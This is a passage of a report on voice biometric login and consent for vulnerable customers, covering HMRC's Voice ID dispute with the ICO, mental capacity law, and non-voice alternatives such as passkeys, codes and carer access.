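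The standard explains how to measure these rates but doesn't set a pass mark. It covers false speech presented to a microphone, but not a clone fed straight into a telephone call, which NIST calls an injection attack and deals with separately. A bank that buys a detector with a good ISO result should therefore ask whether the laboratory also tested injected audio, and whether any of the genuine speakers were old or had impaired speech.

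### HMRC's seven million voiceprints

The best-documented dispute over voice authentication in the UK was about consent. HMRC launched its Voice ID service in January 2017. According to HMRC's *Privacy impact assessment Voice Biometrics* (2017), an automated system asked callers for their National Insurance number and the usual security questions. It then told them to repeat "my voice is my password" up to five times, until it had three usable recordings, and only then placed them in the queue for an adviser.

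The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. ITPro's *HMRC 'disregards data protection', collecting 5m UK citizens' voice recordings* reports the group's finding that callers had to say "no" three times to avoid enrolling. A confused caller would be unlikely to work this out, so people with dementia who got past the security questions were probably among the least able to refuse.

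The ICO upheld the complaint. In the ICO's *Using biometric data in a fair, transparent and accountable manner* (2019), the deputy commissioner explains that HMRC had collected seven million voice records without telling callers that they could decline, or that declining would not count against them. The commissioner found that HMRC had given "little or no consideration" to data protection principles. HMRC also had not adequately assessed the data protection risks before the launch. The privacy assessment that describes the calls is dated March 2017, two months after the launch.

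Consent was the only legal basis that could have applied, and for biometric data it has to be explicit. The ICO also considered the imbalance of power between HMRC and its callers. The law firm Birketts notes that this imbalance was greatest for people who relied on HMRC for benefits. Someone who has to get through an automated system to speak to an adviser about a late payment is poorly placed to object to any step in it.

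HMRC tried to get consent afterwards. DWF's *The ICO takes Enforcement Action against HMRC* (2019) reports that only about 1.25 million of the seven million people replied, and that about 20% of those who replied, roughly 250,000, refused. HMRC kept the records of everyone who hadn't replied and of some who had refused.

The ICO issued HMRC a preliminary notice on 4 April 2019, according to its public statement, reposted as *UK ICO says that voice data collected unlawfully by HMRC should be deleted* (2019). The final notice followed on 9 May and gave HMRC 28 days to delete every voiceprint it held without explicit consent. HMRC's chief executive had already announced on 3 May, in *Letter from Sir Jonathan Thompson to HMRC Data Protection Officer* (Thompson, 2019), that the department would delete about five million records and keep about 1.5 million from customers who had explicitly agreed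 since October 2018. He said that Voice ID was popular and more secure, and would continue. Computer Weekly reports that 160,000 people had already asked HMRC to delete their recordings.

The service had about 1.5 million users in mid-2025, according to ACCA's *Digital first services from HMRC*. HMRC then began to expand it, starting with the Pay As You Earn income tax line in July and adding National Insurance in November. An adviser now offers enrolment and, if the customer agrees, transfers them to the recording system at the end of the call. HMRC asks for consent again every three years and deletes the voiceprint after seven years if the customer hasn't renewed consent. The new procedure should be easier for someone with a poor memory, who can ask the adviser what the voiceprint is for and no longer has to finish enrolling before getting an answer about their tax.

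### The ethics group's test for fake voices

The Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group, which advises the Home Office, studied HMRC's service just before the relaunch. Its *Briefing note on the ethical issues arising from the public sector use* (2025) makes six recommendations, including that organisations should show that their system isn't biased, treat every recording they might use as biometric data, have trained staff who can intervene, and set up an independent ethics group. It also recommends that the government give a regulator power over the technology in both the public and private sectors.

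The remaining recommendation, the most demanding, is that an organisation must have an effective way to exclude false voices, keep it up to date, and suspend the service if it can't detect them "reliably and consistently". The group doesn't define those words. Few services would pass on a strict reading, since even the best detectors in ASVspoof 5 made several times as many errors on other collections of speech, but on a looser reading a bank could keep its service running just because it has a detector. HMRC's *Voice Identification Privacy Notice* says that its security measures "will identify and stop" any copying of a customer's voice, but gives no test results.

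The group is less helpful on disability. It lists age and disability as legally protected characteristics, but its examples of characteristics likely to affect a voice are sex, gender reassignment and ethnicity. It also points out that false rejections can unfairly exclude groups of people and stop them seeing their own records.

### Consent from someone who is losing capacity

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that an adult can make a decision unless there is evidence that they can't. To have capacity, a person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it up and communicate a choice. The test applies to a particular decision at a particular time. A diagnosis of dementia doesn't by itself show that a person lacks capacity, and neither does forgetting the conversation the next day. Many people with mild dementia could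 therefore give valid consent to a voiceprint if somebody explained it simply.

Consent must also be freely given, which is a problem when people rely on voice login because they can't remember security answers. HMRC tells customers that they can decline voice login and keep answering security questions. This gives most people a real choice, but someone who can't answer the questions has to provide a voiceprint or lose telephone access. The bank or tax office could fix this by offering another method that doesn't test memory.

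Suppose a woman enrols her voiceprint with HMRC at 72, fully understanding what she has agreed to, but can no longer follow the question when HMRC asks her to renew her consent at 75. Unlike the five million people whose records HMRC deleted, she did give valid consent. Data protection law has no rule that valid consent ends when a person loses capacity, or that it lasts for ever. Deleting the voiceprint would take away her login just as she becomes most dependent on it, but keeping it would leave HMRC holding biometric data about someone who can no longer object.

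Withdrawing consent can be difficult too. The privacy notice requires customers to pass either the voice check or the security questions before HMRC will delete or re-record a voiceprint. Someone whose voice has changed and whose memory has failed can do neither. European and UK law both require withdrawing consent to be as easy as giving it, so HMRC should at least let its Extra Support Team handle these requests.

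In England and Wales, the usual way for someone else to manage a customer's money is a lasting power of attorney for property and financial affairs. The customer must make it while they still have capacity. Once it is registered, the attorney can act straight away with the customer's permission, and can continue after the customer loses capacity. An ordinary power of attorney ends when the customer loses capacity, and so does a third-party mandate, a simple form that lets a relative use the customer's bank account. A family that has arranged nothing may have to ask the Court of Protection to appoint a deputy. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own versions of these powers.

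An attorney can run someone's bank account and would have a good case for asking the bank to delete that person's voiceprint. It is less clear that authority over someone's money includes authority to agree to new biometric recordings of them. Guidance in HMRC's *Debt Management and Banking Manual*, which predates the 2025 expansion, says agents and other third parties can't use Voice ID, so an attorney would need a separate login.

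It would be sensible for the bank to ask customers at enrolment what should happen to their voiceprint if they can no longer decide, and whom the bank should contact. Few people would object to answering, and their answers would be good evidence of their wishes later.

### Signs of illness in a recording

Speech can contain signs of dementia, such as long pauses and trouble finding words, which is why the companies Winterlight and Novoic exist. If a bank stores recordings of its customers for years, someone could try to infer illness from them. A short passphrase reveals much less than a conversation, but even a steady fall in match scores might be a sign of a change in health, though a new phone or false teeth could equally explain it.

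UK and EU law give health data the same special protection as biometric data used to identify people. A bank that used software to look for symptoms in a voice recording would be processing health data and would need a legal basis, which consent to a login check wouldn't provide. A recording doesn't become health data merely because an expert could find symptoms in it. HMRC says it uses voiceprints only to identify callers, though it may also use the data to investigate fraud.

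A bank might want to screen customers' voices for signs of dementia because the FCA expects firms to notice vulnerable customers, and an early warning could prompt an offer of help. But a false alarm could lead staff to doubt a healthy customer's decisions, and after a correct warning, a customer would learn of a possible diagnosis from her bank. Asking customers whether they need support is slower but much safer.

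Deleting the audio would reduce the risk. NIST tells organisations to erase biometric samples immediately after updating a template with them. HMRC stores the recordings as well as the voiceprints. However, old recordings can spare customers from enrolling again after a change of supplier, and can help fraud victims dispute calls. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the short enrolment phrases, keep recordings of disputed calls until the dispute is over, and delete the rest.

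### Alternatives that don't depend on a voice

| Method | Mental demand | Device needed | Resistance to voice cloning | Evidence with impaired users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey with fingerprint or face | Low, until the device asks for its PIN | Smartphone, tablet or computer | Very high | People with dyslexia reported fairly good experiences of phone biometrics; no trial of passkeys in dementia |
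| Single-use code | Moderate: read, hold and copy digits | Usually a telephone | High, unless the customer reads the code to a fraudster | Hard for many people with dyslexia; four people with dementia and four supporters found a four-digit version easy |
| Hardware token | Low for a button, moderate for a displayed code | The token, and often a computer | High, and very high for a button | No trial in either group |
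| Call to a known number | Low to moderate: answer, and remember why | The telephone on file | High against a remote attacker | Indirect: people with dementia said call blockers might stop automated calls |
| Delegated access for a carer | None for the customer | The carer's own device | Depends on how the carer logs in | Interviews show the need; no trial of the login itself |

All these methods resist voice cloning better than a voice check alone, because a copy of the customer's voice isn't enough to complete any of them. They differ much more in how well they protect a customer who is talking to a fraudster.

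A passkey is the strongest in that respect. The customer's device holds a secret key, and the bank holds a matching public key. At login, the bank sends a random number, the customer unlocks the secret key with a fingerprint or face, and the device uses it to sign the number. The bank then checks the signature with the public key. The secret key never leaves the device during login, and each passkey works only with the website it was made for, so a customer who lands on a fake site cannot give the passkey away. NIST classifies passkeys as resistant to phishing, and W3C says that unlocking with a fingerprint or face is not a cognitive function test.

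Passkeys have two weaknesses for these customers. First, if the fingerprint or face check fails, the device normally asks for its PIN, which the customer has to remember. Fingerprint checks often failed for older people using an old sensor in Grindrod and colleagues' experiment. Second, passkeys work with websites and apps, so a bank can't use one on an ordinary landline call. If the caller has the bank's app, the bank can ask them to confirm the call there, but a fraudster impersonating the customer could tell them on another line to confirm it.

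Codes are easier to steal, because a customer can read one out to a criminal. NIST says no code typed in by hand resists phishing, since the criminal can pass it on to the real site at once. It places extra restrictions on codes sent over the telephone network. Organisations that use these codes must offer at least one unrestricted alternative and should look for warning signs such as a recent change of SIM card.

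Hardware tokens range from a USB key with a button to a device that displays six digits. Pressing the button requires no reading or copying, but the digits cause the same trouble as a texted code, and the small screen makes them harder to read. People can lose either kind, and someone with dementia may not remember what it is for.

A call to a known number works with a landline, so it is the most practical of these methods for someone who has never owned a smartphone. But it gives no protection against someone in the same house.

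Delegated access is the only method that still works when the customer can no longer manage any login. The carer signs in with their own passkey or token. The bank could give the carer view-only access or cap their spending, while the customer keeps a small separate account for everyday purchases. A dishonest carer could still steal within those limits.
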